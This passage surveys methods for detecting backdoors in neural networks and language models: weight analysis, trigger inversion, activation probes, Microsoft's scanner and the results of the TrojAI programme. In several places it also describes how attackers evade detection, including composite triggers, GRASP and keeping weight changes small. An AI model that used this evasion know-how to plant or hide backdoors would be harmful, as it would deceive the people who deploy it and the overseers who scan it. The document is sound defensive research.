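Many suspect models are fine-tuned versions of a published one. The defender can subtract the published weights and examine only what the fine-tuning changed. Suppose a weight is 0.8000 in the base model, 0.8003 after benign fine-tuning and 0.8030 after an attacker's. Among unrelated models, where the same weight might be anywhere between −1 and 1, a difference of 0.0027 is too small to stand out. Subtracting the base weight leaves changes of 0.0003 and 0.0030, so the attacker's change is ten times the benign one.

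Reese and colleagues say that a single known source model made detection significantly easier, and TrojAI's evaluators trained models from scratch whenever they could, partly to avoid this. Their tests of the sorting detector's unsorted version give some idea of how much a known source model helps. Without subtraction, its ROC-AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.90 in one object-detection round and from 0.97 to 0.90 in a question-answering round. It did not change in two reinforcement-learning rounds, and in a second object-detection round the detector was close to chance with or without subtraction.

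Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights helps only if the defender has the true base model and that model is clean. If the attacker poisoned the base model's pretraining data, both models contain the same backdoor, and the subtraction removes most of the evidence.

People share a LoRA adapter as a small separate file that contains the change to the weights, $\Delta W = BA$, so the defender doesn't need to subtract the base model's weights to find it. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (February 2026), Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues computed five statistics from the singular values of each of four attention matrices, which control how a language model combines information from different tokens. They used the resulting 20 numbers per adapter in a logistic regression, a classifier that adds up weighted features and converts the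 total into a probability. It separated clean adapters from poisoned ones with 100% accuracy on test adapters that it had not been trained on and that came from several kinds of task. The result held for three base models of 2 to 3 billion parameters.

One useful statistic of this kind is spectral entropy, which measures how evenly a change is spread over different directions. If four directions account for equal shares of the change, the entropy is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. If one direction accounts for 97% and the others for 1% each, it is about 0.17. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) computes this for 196 weight matrices in a model of 1.5 billion parameters, along with a simpler measure of size,

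$$\frac{\|BA\|_F}{\sqrt{d_{in}\,d_{out}}},$$

where $\|BA\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries and $d_{in}$ and $d_{out}$ are the matrix's dimensions. The result is the typical size of an entry in the correction. Simple statistics of this size were enough to separate every clean adapter in the test group from every backdoored one.

An earlier method in the same work ran each adapter on test prompts. That method needs more computation as prompts are added, and the prompts must contain tokens close to those of an unknown trigger. Reading the weights avoids both problems. But the size of a correction also depends on the learning rate, the amount of training and the data, so a classifier might flag a clean adapter that was trained unusually intensively if its own training data included no similar adapters. An attacker who knew the statistic could presumably keep it small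 during training. Reese and colleagues list such deliberate evasion as a weakness of weight analysis in general.

### Searching for a trigger in pictures

Trigger inversion needs the model, its weights (to compute gradients) and usually a few clean inputs. Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, is the standard example. For each class $t$, the program looks for a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$ that minimise

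$$\sum_x \ell\big(t,\; f((1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta)\big) + \lambda\,|m|.$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ runs over clean pictures, and $\ell$ is low when the model assigns the altered picture to class $t$. The mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The pattern replaces the original pixel where $m$ is 1 and leaves it unchanged where $m$ is 0. The term $|m|$ is the sum of the mask's values, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty on large masks.

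Every class has some pattern that will produce it, if only because the search could paste in a whole picture of that class. The method relies on the backdoored class needing a much smaller one. Suppose a classifier has seven classes and the search ends with masks covering 92, 105, 88, 110, 97, 101 and 14 pixels. The median is 97. The distances from it are 5, 8, 9, 13, 0, 4 and 83, and their median is 8. Neural Cleanse multiplies this by 1.4826, a constant that makes it comparable to a standard deviation, and gets about 11.9. The last class then scores

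$$\frac{97 - 14}{11.9} \approx 7.$$

The program treats an unusually small mask with a score above 2 as suspicious, so it flags the seventh class and returns the 14-pixel pattern. The defender can paste that pattern onto new pictures and see whether the model classifies them differently.

An attacker can defeat this test with a larger trigger. If the trigger in the example had covered 90 pixels, the seventh class would have looked like all the others. An Instagram-style photo filter used as a trigger changes every pixel, so it has no small mask to find. Later methods widened the search to cover such triggers. FeatureRE, from the TrojAI team led by Purdue, looks for patterns among the features inside the network, and UNICORN also learns a transformation of the picture, because a trigger that is complicated in pixels may be simple in another representation. The search also finds natural trojans.

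The number of searches depends on what the defender assumes about the attack. A model with 100 classes needs 100 searches if the trigger works on every picture, but 100 × 99 = 9,900 if it turns only one class into one other. K-Arm, another of the Purdue team's methods, divides the work into short rounds and spends most of its time on the classes whose masks are shrinking fastest. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with methods that search every class. K-Arm keeps some randomness in its choices because early results can mislead. In one backdoored model, the true target's mask was still larger than many others in the fifth round.

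Object detectors, which find and label several things in one picture, give scanners even more possibilities to search. Reese and colleagues report that older scanners needed about 50 hours for a model in a TrojAI round with a ten-minute limit. The Purdue team's ODSCAN needed a few hundred seconds. It discards unlikely pairs of classes early and considers only polygonal patches, on the assumption that an attacker in the physical world will use something that can be stuck to an object. It would not search for a trigger of another form.

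An attacker can also make the search harder. A gradient-based search improves a pattern a little at a time, so it works better when patterns close to the trigger already have some effect. Researchers at Indiana University found that existing backdoors tend to have this property. They then built GRASP, which can be added to an attack to reshape how the model responds to patterns near the trigger. It got past gradient-based searches without making the trigger less effective.

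### Words, long triggers and conditions

Text does not allow small steps. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but there is nothing halfway between "table" and "river". PICCOLO, also from the Purdue team, solves this by replacing each unknown word with a list of probabilities over the whole vocabulary. The model then receives the average of the words' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside it:

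$$e = \sum_i p_i\,e_i, \qquad \sum_i p_i = 1.$$

Suppose three words have the one-number embeddings 1, 4 and −2, with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The model receives their weighted average, $0.2 + 2.8 - 0.2 = 2.8$. The program can compute how the target's score would change if the second word became slightly more probable, and adjust the probabilities accordingly.

A blend of word embeddings doesn't correspond to any actual word, so it may produce the attacker's output even though no actual word does. PICCOLO therefore runs a second test on each of the most probable words in the blend, checking whether the model's decision is unusually sensitive to that word's presence. It does not have to recover the full trigger. On 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, it reached a ROC-AUC of around 0.9.

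DBS, a later method from the same team, pushes the blend towards a single word. It gives each word a score $z_i$ and computes $p_i$ in proportion to $e^{z_i/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while a temperature of 0.2 gives the first word more than 0.99. Starting with a low temperature tends to trap the search on a wrong word, so DBS starts with a higher one and changes it during the search, gradually narrowing the candidates.

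Long triggers are harder to find. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, so there are about $2.6\times10^{22}$ possible five-token sequences. A search can use gradients to avoid trying them all, but only if a partly correct trigger has some effect on the model's output. A composite backdoor removes that partial effect. In one version that Reese and colleagues describe, the attacker places one phrase in the system prompt and another in the user's message, and trains the model to behave normally if either is missing. While the first phrase is wrong, changing the second makes almost no difference to the output, so the gradients don't indicate which changes would bring the search closer to the trigger.

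Searching for a trigger is easier when its structure is known. TIJO, from a team at SRI, handles models that answer questions about pictures and have a trigger split between the picture and the text. Its designers knew that the trigger had two parts and where each one went, so TIJO searches for both at once. This raised the ROC-AUC from 0.6 to 0.92 on a set of such models. Reese and colleagues conclude more generally that inversion assumes a small, consistent trigger and struggles when several triggers share a target or when the trigger looks like ordinary data.

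For language models that write free text, the Purdue team switched from searching for the trigger to searching for the attacker's output. Their method, BAIT, relies on a side effect of training a model to give a fixed response. If a backdoor makes a model answer "Click this link for details", training on that sentence also makes the model very likely to follow "Click" with "this", even without the trigger. BAIT gives the model ordinary prompts, tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of the answer, and checks whether the model continues with the same high-confidence sequence for every prompt. In the team's tests on 125 language models, BAIT averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for adapted methods that searched for triggers.

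BAIT works only if the attacker's target output is a fixed string. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a backdoor with no such string. When a certain phrase opens the prompt, the model agrees with whatever answer the user has suggested, right or wrong. If the user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model says Quito, so its output changes with the question and the suggested answer.

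*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a backdoored model to output its own trigger. This requires a training run on each suspect model, which is much more work than a scan.

### Reading activations

The simplest activation method is a linear probe, which measures how far one layer's activations lie along a chosen direction. To find the direction, a defender can record the activations for two contrasting inputs and subtract one set from the other. Suppose a layer has two activations, with values (3, 1) for one input and (1, 1) for the other. The difference, (2, 0), is the direction. To score an input, the defender multiplies each activation by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. The original inputs score 6 and 2, so a natural threshold is the midpoint, 4. A new input with activations (2.5, 4) scores 5, which is above the threshold, and one with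 (0.9, 4) scores 1.8, which is below it.

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers applied linear probes to the models from the *Sleeper Agents* experiment. The contrasting inputs used to build the probes could be as generic as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, followed by "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. Neither version contained the trigger or mentioned the planted behaviour. The probes still separated prompts that would make the model misbehave from those that would not, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99 for both insecure code and insults.

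That figure is for ranking prompts, whereas the scores for weight analysis and trigger inversion are for ranking whole models. The probe can flag a triggered prompt when it arrives, so it is useful for monitoring a model in operation. It can't clear a model beforehand, because there is nothing for it to detect when the model has received only clean prompts. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, since the attacker eventually supplies it. But the model must represent the backdoor behaviour internally as dangerous or deceptive, which it might not do if the behaviour is, for example, recommending one brand of shoe.

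The result also may not carry over fully to other models. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* suggests that the probes may have worked because the sleeper agents were too simple a test. Hubinger and colleagues trained them to switch sharply between two modes, and a sharp switch is probably easy to detect. Deception that developed some other way might look different in the activations.

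Most other signals in the activations are easy to see once someone has the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in backdoored versions of BERT, some attention heads (the components that determine which tokens influence which) concentrate heavily on the trigger. This concentration does not appear on clean inputs. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many separate features, on models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that were backdoored to switch from English to French or German. The features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the researchers had planted the triggers and knew what they were.

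They also found that a feature that detects the trigger does not necessarily control what the model does next. Some features registered the trigger, others passed that information along, and others tracked the output language. Switching off the features that passed the information along could suppress the backdoor, but switching off the feature that best detected the trigger might not.

Qin, Hua and colleagues studied how a defender who already knows the backdoored behaviour could find its trigger. They considered only triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028, rather than by a particular string of words. Their methods learn a steering vector, a set of numbers that pushes the model into the backdoored behaviour when added to its activations, and then look for sparse-autoencoder features that resemble it. If the nearest feature concerns dates, the trigger probably does too.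 The methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Defenders can sometimes detect a backdoor using only ordinary inputs, if they know what sensible behaviour looks like. SRI's team examined game-playing agents that are supposed to avoid lava, and measured how much each part of the scene affected the agent's choice. In the example from Reese and colleagues, lava counted against moving forward for a clean agent but not for a backdoored one. The detector needed no trigger, but it did need a set of agents already labelled clean or backdoored. It kept a ROC-AUC of 0.98 when the layout of the game changed.

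### Microsoft's scanner for language models

In February 2026, Microsoft released research on a scanner that combines parts of these approaches. It is designed to need only the model's files, with no extra training and no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. The method in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) relies on models' tendency to memorise the data that planted their backdoor. A defender may therefore be able to extract the trigger from the model instead of searching the whole vocabulary for it.

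The program feeds the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this 510 times with different sampling settings. The model often produces whole training examples, trigger included. In the backdoored models with a fixed response, the trigger turned up in between 54% and 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model. The program then picks out fragments that recur across outputs, cuts them into short sequences of tokens, and tests each one as a possible trigger by looking for three signatures:

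- Attention. The tokens of a trigger attend to one another, and the rest of the prompt pays them little attention, as if the model were processing the trigger separately.
- Entropy. The model's output becomes more predictable, because the backdoor narrows the range of likely answers.
- Divergence. The answer the model would have given without the candidate becomes very unlikely.

For a candidate $x$ and a test prompt $p$, the program computes a loss for each and adds them up:

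$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{attn}(x,p) + \delta L_{ent}(x,p) + \zeta L_{div}(x,p)\big],$$

where $P$ is the set of test prompts and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights. A low total is suspicious. The divergence term is the average log-probability of the original answer's tokens, divided by the log of the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 32,000, it is about −0.07 if each token of the original answer keeps a probability of 0.5, and about −0.67 if the candidate drives that probability down to 0.001. The program keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

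A detector does not need to find the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often work, and in the smallest model a single trigger token set off the backdoor about half the time. How well partial triggers worked differed considerably between the two families of larger models they tested, with no clear pattern by size.

The scanner was tested on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) whose backdoor produced a fixed hateful sentence, and five of the six whose backdoor produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. BAIT and ICLScan were also run on some of the fixed-sentence models. ICLScan uses examples in the prompt and has to know the attacker's output.

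| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner (% detected) | BAIT (% detected) | ICLScan (% detected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83 | did not finish in 24 hours | 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67 | 43 | 0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100 | 92 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83 | 77 | 42 |

BAIT did much worse here than in its developers' tests, but the comparison may not be exact. BAIT's percentages correspond to 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13, while the listed groups have 6 and 12 models.

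The search missed the trigger in five models in the first group, for two reasons. In two Llama models, the step that looks for recurring fragments did not find the trigger. In the other three models, the search selected pieces of the hateful sentence over the trigger, probably because the models had memorised that sentence as thoroughly as the trigger and it affected the same internal signals.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even with a true rate of 20%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms among 13. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold when a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike. Those tests used only the score for fixed responses. Bullwinkel and colleagues give no results on clean models for insecure code. One of their five insecure-code detections came from a code fragment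 that looked nothing like the trigger, and such a fragment could conceivably make a clean model write worse code too.

The claim that the program needs no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour is truer of its search for triggers than of its test for whether a candidate is real. For that test, it used one score for repeated answers and another for security flaws. A backdoor that did something else would need its own score, which someone would have to devise.

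The test models also suited a method that depends on memorisation. For the fixed-response backdoor, half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples were poisoned, and the model had no further training before the scan. If an attacker instead added 250 documents to a pretraining set, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the model would memorise them much less strongly, and later training might weaken that memory further. The paper itself notes that its tests concentrate on fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train the model to ignore near misses so that partial triggers no longer help the scanner. The scanner also needs the model's files, so outsiders cannot use it on a proprietary model (The Hacker News, 2026).

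*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation premise on a backdoor triggered by a meaning rather than a fixed wording, in this case a user's obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 outputs that the model produced without a prompt was related to the subject. The test covered only the premise, with one sampling setting and outputs of 30 tokens, so the full scanner might have done somewhat better. A score that compared the suspect model with another model did make that output stand out, but the text was about Harry Potter without the obsessive tone and would not have set off the backdoor.

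## What the TrojAI programme measured

Most of the detection results described so far come from researchers who tested their own detectors on models they had built or chosen. In TrojAI, research teams wrote the detectors, and a separate group of evaluators built the models and kept many of them hidden.

IARPA met prospective bidders in February 2019 and published its call for proposals that May. Work began in 2020 under four main contractors: ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International. The evaluators came from NIST, Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratory. In 2022 the agency extended the programme to more kinds of model, and to removing backdoors as well as finding them. The final report by Reese and colleagues is dated 23 January 2026, but the last dataset is from December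 2024, so the scores do not cover newer models.

### How the blind tests worked

For each round, the evaluators trained a collection of clean and backdoored models and usually split it three ways. They published a training set, which the teams used to develop their detectors. They withheld a test set for scoring and a holdout set to check whether a team had tuned its detector to the test set through repeated attempts. Teams could submit a detector, as a packaged program, about twice a day at most. NIST ran the program on its own machines, cut off from the internet, so the teams could not inspect the hidden models by hand. It then posted the score on a public leaderboard.

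The 19,264 models came from 27 datasets:

| Kind of model | Datasets | Models | Share of models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (smaller models for one task) | 6 | 6,882 | 36 |
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 | 35 |
| Cybersecurity | 6 | 2,568 | 13 |
| Reinforcement-learning agents | 4 | 1,912 | 10 |
| Object detection | 2 | 918 | 5 |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 | 1 |

The language models had up to 9 billion parameters. They were 1% of the models but took up a quarter of the storage, which helps explain why there were so few.

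The backdoors varied as much as the models. One made an object detector miss a zebra with a patch on it but still detect the rest of the herd. Another made a navigation agent head for an obstacle when other moving objects flanked or followed it. A backdoored language model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised a fictional product. In the image rounds, a trigger might work only on one class of object, in one position or in one colour. During training, the evaluators often put the same trigger on other classes with the correct labels, so that the network learned the exact combination instead of reacting to the trigger alone.

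They also filtered the models. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), which documents the unreleased models, explains that some were spares and others missed the required accuracy or attack success rate. Reese and colleagues count 28,235 unreleased models, more than the rounds used. The scores therefore mostly apply to backdoors that work reliably in models that perform well. Most attackers would want such a backdoor, but one weakened by a user's fine-tuning might not have passed the filter.

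The filter missed some problems. In the largest dataset, which contained 2,664 models that classify the sentiment of reviews, some of the supposedly clean models turned out to be poisoned. Teams also solved that round immediately, and the evaluators left it out of their later analysis of what makes detection hard.

Over time, the evaluators released fewer training models to push teams towards detectors that need few examples. The sentiment round of March 2021 came with 1,656 training models, a question-answering round in August 2023 with 120, and a language-model round in October 2024 with 11. The last of these is closest to the situation of a user who has downloaded one suspicious model.

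### Why the main score changed

A detector in TrojAI gives each model a probability $p$ of having a backdoor. At first the evaluators ranked detectors by cross-entropy,

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if model $i$ has a backdoor and 0 if it is clean. Lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and the target for the early rounds was half of that, about 0.345.

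Cross-entropy depends on a detector's confidence as well as its accuracy. Suppose one detector assigns every backdoored model a 0.6 probability of being backdoored and every clean model 0.4. It separates the two groups perfectly, but its cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$, which misses the target. A second detector outputs only 0.99 or 0.01 and is wrong about 5% of models of each kind. Its cross-entropy is about 0.24, which meets the target. If it output 0.9999 or 0.0001 instead, with the same mistakes, it would score 0.46 and miss the target.

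Teams soon learned to avoid extreme answers and spent a lot of time adjusting probabilities that were already on the right side of 0.5. The evaluators eventually made ROC-AUC the main score because it depends only on how a detector ranks the models. In the example, the first detector gets 1.0 and the second 0.95. The problem also occurred in practice, in a 2023 round with agents that cross a field of lava, where six detectors from one team averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.999 but a cross-entropy of 0.448.

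ROC-AUC measures how well a detector's scores rank models, but a user deciding whether to run a model also needs to know how high a score should be before they reject it.

### What the detectors scored

The next table gives the best cross-entropy that any single detector achieved on the hidden test models in eight early rounds. The last column is for a combination of detectors. Researchers at Johns Hopkins took the best detector from each team that met a minimum standard and trained a set of decision trees to turn the detectors' outputs into one probability.

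| Round | Best single detector | Combined detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.303 | 0.260 |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.324 | 0.334 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.322 | 0.228 |
| Sentiment, April 2021 | 0.256 | 0.146 |
| Names in text, May 2021 | 0.297 | 0.164 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.307 | 0.191 |
| Text, January 2022 | 0.303 | 0.256 |
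| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.247 | 0.210 |

In each of these rounds, at least one detector beat the 0.345 target. Many of the best scores are only slightly below the target, which may reflect the teams' incentives as much as the difficulty of the models. Reese and colleagues observe that after beating a round, teams tended to move on to more experimental methods that scored worse.

Combining detectors helped in ten of the eleven rounds that the Johns Hopkins group examined, but by very different amounts. It nearly halved the cross-entropy in the April 2021 sentiment round and slightly increased it in the August 2020 image round. The comparison also favours the combination, because the researchers chose each team's best detector by its score on the test models and trained the combination on other labelled models from the same hidden set. A user would need a similar set of labelled models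 to train such a combination.

One reason for the uneven gains may be that detectors make the same mistakes. Reese and colleagues explain the benefit of combining them with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If three detectors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3\times 0.8^2\times 0.2 = 0.896.$$

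If all three detectors miss the same backdoors, a majority vote is still right only 80% of the time. Detectors that search for the same kind of trigger are likely to miss some of the same backdoors.

The evaluators' analysis gives ROC-AUC for later rounds, and the next table lists the team with the highest average in each. Except in the last row, the averages cover only detectors that passed a quality threshold. The evaluators lowered this threshold for the Windows round because no detector met the usual one. A team's best detector may have done better than its average.

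| Round | Test models | Highest team average (ROC-AUC) | Detectors averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 0.959 | 19 |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 120 | 0.976 | 17 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.898 | 10 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 240 | 0.987 | 1 |
| Lava-crossing agents, August 2023 | 296 | 0.999 | 6 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 120 | 0.998 | 3 |
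| Windows malware, August 2024 | 462 | 0.723 | 4 |
| Language models, October 2024 | 136 | below 0.6 for every detector | all submitted |

Model size does not explain all of these differences. The Windows malware models took up about 3 megabytes each, less than half as much as the Android ones, yet their backdoors were far harder to detect. The gap is also not due to the number of training models, which was 120 in both rounds.

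The Android round also shows how hard it is to predict difficulty. The evaluators wanted a difficult round, so they first tried existing detection methods on their models. The best of these reached 0.87 overall and 0.62 against one type of attack. The teams, who had the training models, then got almost everything right.

In the October 2024 language-model round, every detector had a cross-entropy above 1.0, which is worse than answering 0.5 for every model. Six months earlier, four detectors had achieved a ROC-AUC of 1.0 on another set of language models. Reese and colleagues suggest that the earlier round was easy because the evaluators had trained those models to recognise fixed phrases and give fixed responses, and a model given the first word of a trigger would supply the rest. The evaluators then switched to backdoors that change the content of an answer, such as the ones that add advertisements,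 so there was no fixed response to find. This change probably explains much of the drop, though the later round also had different models and a larger test set.

### Detectors fitted to one round

A detector can score well even if it has memorised its training models or works only on models made in the same way as those in its round, so the evaluators checked for both problems.

To look for memorisation, Reese and colleagues ran detectors from the February 2021 image round on the training, test and holdout models. Three early submissions from the Purdue team did very well on the training models and poorly on both hidden sets. The team's next submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and it beat the round. None of the three teams whose results the paper plots did much better on the test set than on the holdout set, which suggests that they were not learning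 the hidden answers through repeated submissions to the leaderboard.

Specialisation was a more serious problem. The evaluators tested detectors from each of three successive image rounds on models from the other two. This was a mild test, because the models in all three rounds classified artificial traffic signs on photographs of roads.

| Detectors built for | Result on the other two rounds |
|---|---|
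| August 2020 | Purdue's carried over slightly to December 2020 and poorly to February 2021; SRI's carried over slightly to both |
| December 2020 | Some of Purdue's also worked on August 2020, but none worked well on February 2021; those from ARM and UC San Diego worked poorly on both |
| February 2021 | Some of Purdue's also worked well on August 2020 and moderately on December 2020; SRI's did not carry over to either |

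Purdue's detectors became more general as the team saw more kinds of model, which was one of the programme's aims. But even its best work for December 2020 was of little use on the models released two months later. Anyone scanning a downloaded model faces a similar problem, since the model was not part of any TrojAI round and the attacker may not have used the evaluators' methods.

The evaluators could not measure transfer between domains in the same way, because a detector built for image classifiers usually cannot take a language model as input. Reese and colleagues report that methods that worked in one domain often failed in another, and that teams had to do significant work to adapt them. This report is based on the teams' experience over several years, not on a controlled test.

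Detectors can also stop working for mundane reasons. When the evaluators tried to run older image detectors on the September 2022 models, the detectors could not load the models because a software library had changed.

### Blind spots within a round

Even within a round, a good average can hide a group of models on which detectors do badly. The evaluators looked for such groups by comparing each detector's right and wrong verdicts with the settings used to make the models. For each detector they trained a decision tree to predict its results from those settings, then measured how much each setting contributed to the prediction. These are some of the largest differences, averaged over the better detectors:

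| Round | Easier models | Correct verdicts (%) | Harder models | Correct verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in text, May 2021 | All others | 90 | One type of single-word trigger | 47 |
| Text, January 2022 | All others | 86 | One type of phrase trigger | 32 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | Trained for fewer than 4 passes through the data | 94 | Trained for 4 or more | 75 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | More than 15 classes | 87 | Fewer than 15 | 76 |
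| Question answering, August 2023 | MobileBERT | 94 | Tiny RoBERTa | 74 |

In the January 2022 round, the detectors classified only 32% of the harder group of models correctly. Every model in that group had a backdoor, so the detectors missed about two-thirds of them, even though their average ROC-AUC over the whole round was 0.88. An attacker who knew about this weakness could choose a trigger that exploits it, and detection would then be much less reliable than the average suggests.

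Across the rounds, detectors were often unaffected by the dataset or the choice among well-known architectures, but they were sensitive to training settings such as the number of passes through the data, the learning rate and the batch size. Models trained for fewer passes were harder to classify in the February 2021 image round but easier in the August 2022 object-detection round. A user therefore cannot assume that a scan is more reliable if the model trained for a long time.

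The evidence on what causes the blind spots is also thin, and weaker than the evidence that they exist. Reese and colleagues calculate that the relevant settings in the February 2021 round allowed about 900 million combinations, but they had roughly 300 models. The evaluators had not controlled some of the properties they studied, such as a model's final accuracy, so an effect that seems to come from one property may come from another.

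### Weak backdoors and small tests

The filter on attack success rate kept weaker backdoors out of the main scores, so the evaluators tested 12 models with such backdoors separately. They used the four detectors that had scored 1.0 on the April 2024 language models. The scores fell, in the worst case to about chance. In a question-answering round, however, the median drop was less than 0.05.

The contrast suggests that whether a weak backdoor is harder to find depends on the model and the detector. Detectors that try out possible triggers would plausibly be affected most, because even the right trigger often has no visible effect. Detectors that look for changes in the weights might be affected less if planting the backdoor still altered the weights.

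If clean fine-tuning weakens a backdoor without removing it, a detector that found the backdoor in the original model might miss it in the fine-tuned one.

The April 2024 round also had only 12 test models, so even the perfect scores were weak evidence. Suppose six of the models had backdoors and a detector caught all six. If its true miss rate is $m$, the chance of this happening is $(1-m)^6$. Setting that equal to 5% gives

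$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/6} \approx 0.39.$$

At 95% confidence, the detector might still miss up to 39% of similar backdoors. Its false-alarm rate could be just as high, because the test included only six clean models. The perfect score is unlikely to be pure luck, since a detector that ranked the models at random would put all six backdoored ones on top only once in 924 attempts. But 12 models are too few to show that the detector is reliable.

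### Natural trojans

TrojAI's scoring relies on the evaluators knowing which models they poisoned. If a detector flags an unpoisoned model because of a natural trojan, a weakness learned from ordinary data, the result counts as a false alarm even though the weakness is real.

The evaluators first looked for possible examples of these weaknesses in image models. They then probed these candidates with patch attacks, which add a small pattern to a picture to see whether the model's answer changes, and began to characterise the weaknesses they found. They also separately studied natural trojans in large language models.

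Suppose a detector returns a patch that makes a sign classifier answer "speed limit" on the ten pictures used in the search. The patch might exploit some detail of those ten, so the probing stage tests it on new pictures. If it also changes the answer on 90 of 100 new pictures, an attacker could use it, although the test does not show whether anyone planted it.

How much a false alarm matters therefore depends on what the user is deciding. A user deciding whether to deploy the classifier would want to know about the patch in either case, but accusing a supplier of sabotage would require other evidence. Reese and colleagues say some detection methods can also help developers find and fix safety flaws that no attacker caused.

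The evaluators used adversarial training to make planted triggers stand out, but its effect on detectors is unclear. The Johns Hopkins group found signs that it was linked to detector performance in the February 2021 image round and the April 2021 sentiment round, and the studies of natural trojans also found an effect. However, the analysis of training settings found no meaningful effect in the same sentiment round or in the September 2022 image round.

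### One backdoor among many clean models

About half the models in TrojAI had backdoors. This is a sensible way to compare detectors, but it means that a detector's alarm is more likely to be correct in TrojAI than in a public repository, where backdoors are presumably rare.

Suppose one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. The true rate is unknown, so this figure is only for illustration. Scanning 10,000 models would produce on average 0.95 true alarms and

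$$9{,}999\times 0.05 \approx 500$$

false ones. About one alarm in 530 would be genuine. In a collection where half the models have backdoors, the same detector's alarms would be right 95% of the time.

A second scan would help if its errors were independent of the first scan's. With the same error rates, it would reduce the 500 false alarms to 25, and about one in 29 of the remaining alarms would be genuine. In practice the errors probably overlap, because a natural trojan that sets off one detector may set off another. An alarm is most useful when it comes with a candidate trigger that someone can test, although a natural trojan could pass that test too.

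For half of all alarms to be genuine, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,500. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, the evaluators would need to scan more than 31,000 clean models without a single false alarm. The whole programme had roughly 9,600 clean models, spread over many tasks. A high ROC-AUC would not show that the rate is low enough either, because a detector can score 0.99 and still flag far more than one clean model in 10,500.

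These figures apply to mass screening. An organisation that scans one model from a supplier it already distrusts starts with a higher probability of a backdoor, so an alarm is more likely to be correct. If that probability is one in ten before the scan, an alarm from the same detector raises it to about 68%.

### The search for real cases

Reese and colleagues found no coordinated backdoor attack in public repositories. They report that most publicly known cases of poisoned models are academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts, and that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild". They warn against treating this as a guarantee of safety.

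A negative scan is good evidence against the kinds of backdoors the detectors were built to find, but much weaker evidence against a backdoor that has an unfamiliar trigger, is weak, or changes the content of a language model's answers without using a fixed phrase.

Reese and colleagues describe real incidents involving AI systems, but none is a confirmed backdoor with a hidden trigger. Attackers have uploaded models that run malicious code on the user's computer, and have tried to mislead Gmail's spam filter by gradually changing what it learns to accept. Reese and colleagues also cite news reports that an intern at ByteDance allegedly sabotaged the training of a model. Researchers at the security company Wiz found weaknesses in the systems of SAP and Hugging Face that could have let an intruder reach customers' models. These cases show that people attack AI systems and that some could gain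 enough access to alter a model.

Neither the counterfeit OpenAI model of May 2026 nor Microsoft's work on Lazarus has changed this.

### Judgements that go beyond the scores

Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and traditional detection methods obsolete for them. The October 2024 scores support part of this, since no submitted detector did much better than chance. But that was one round, and language models made up 1% of the programme's models. Detectors such as BAIT and Microsoft's scanner have also done well in their developers' tests on backdoors that trigger fixed responses in language models, so "obsolete" is too strong for those backdoors.

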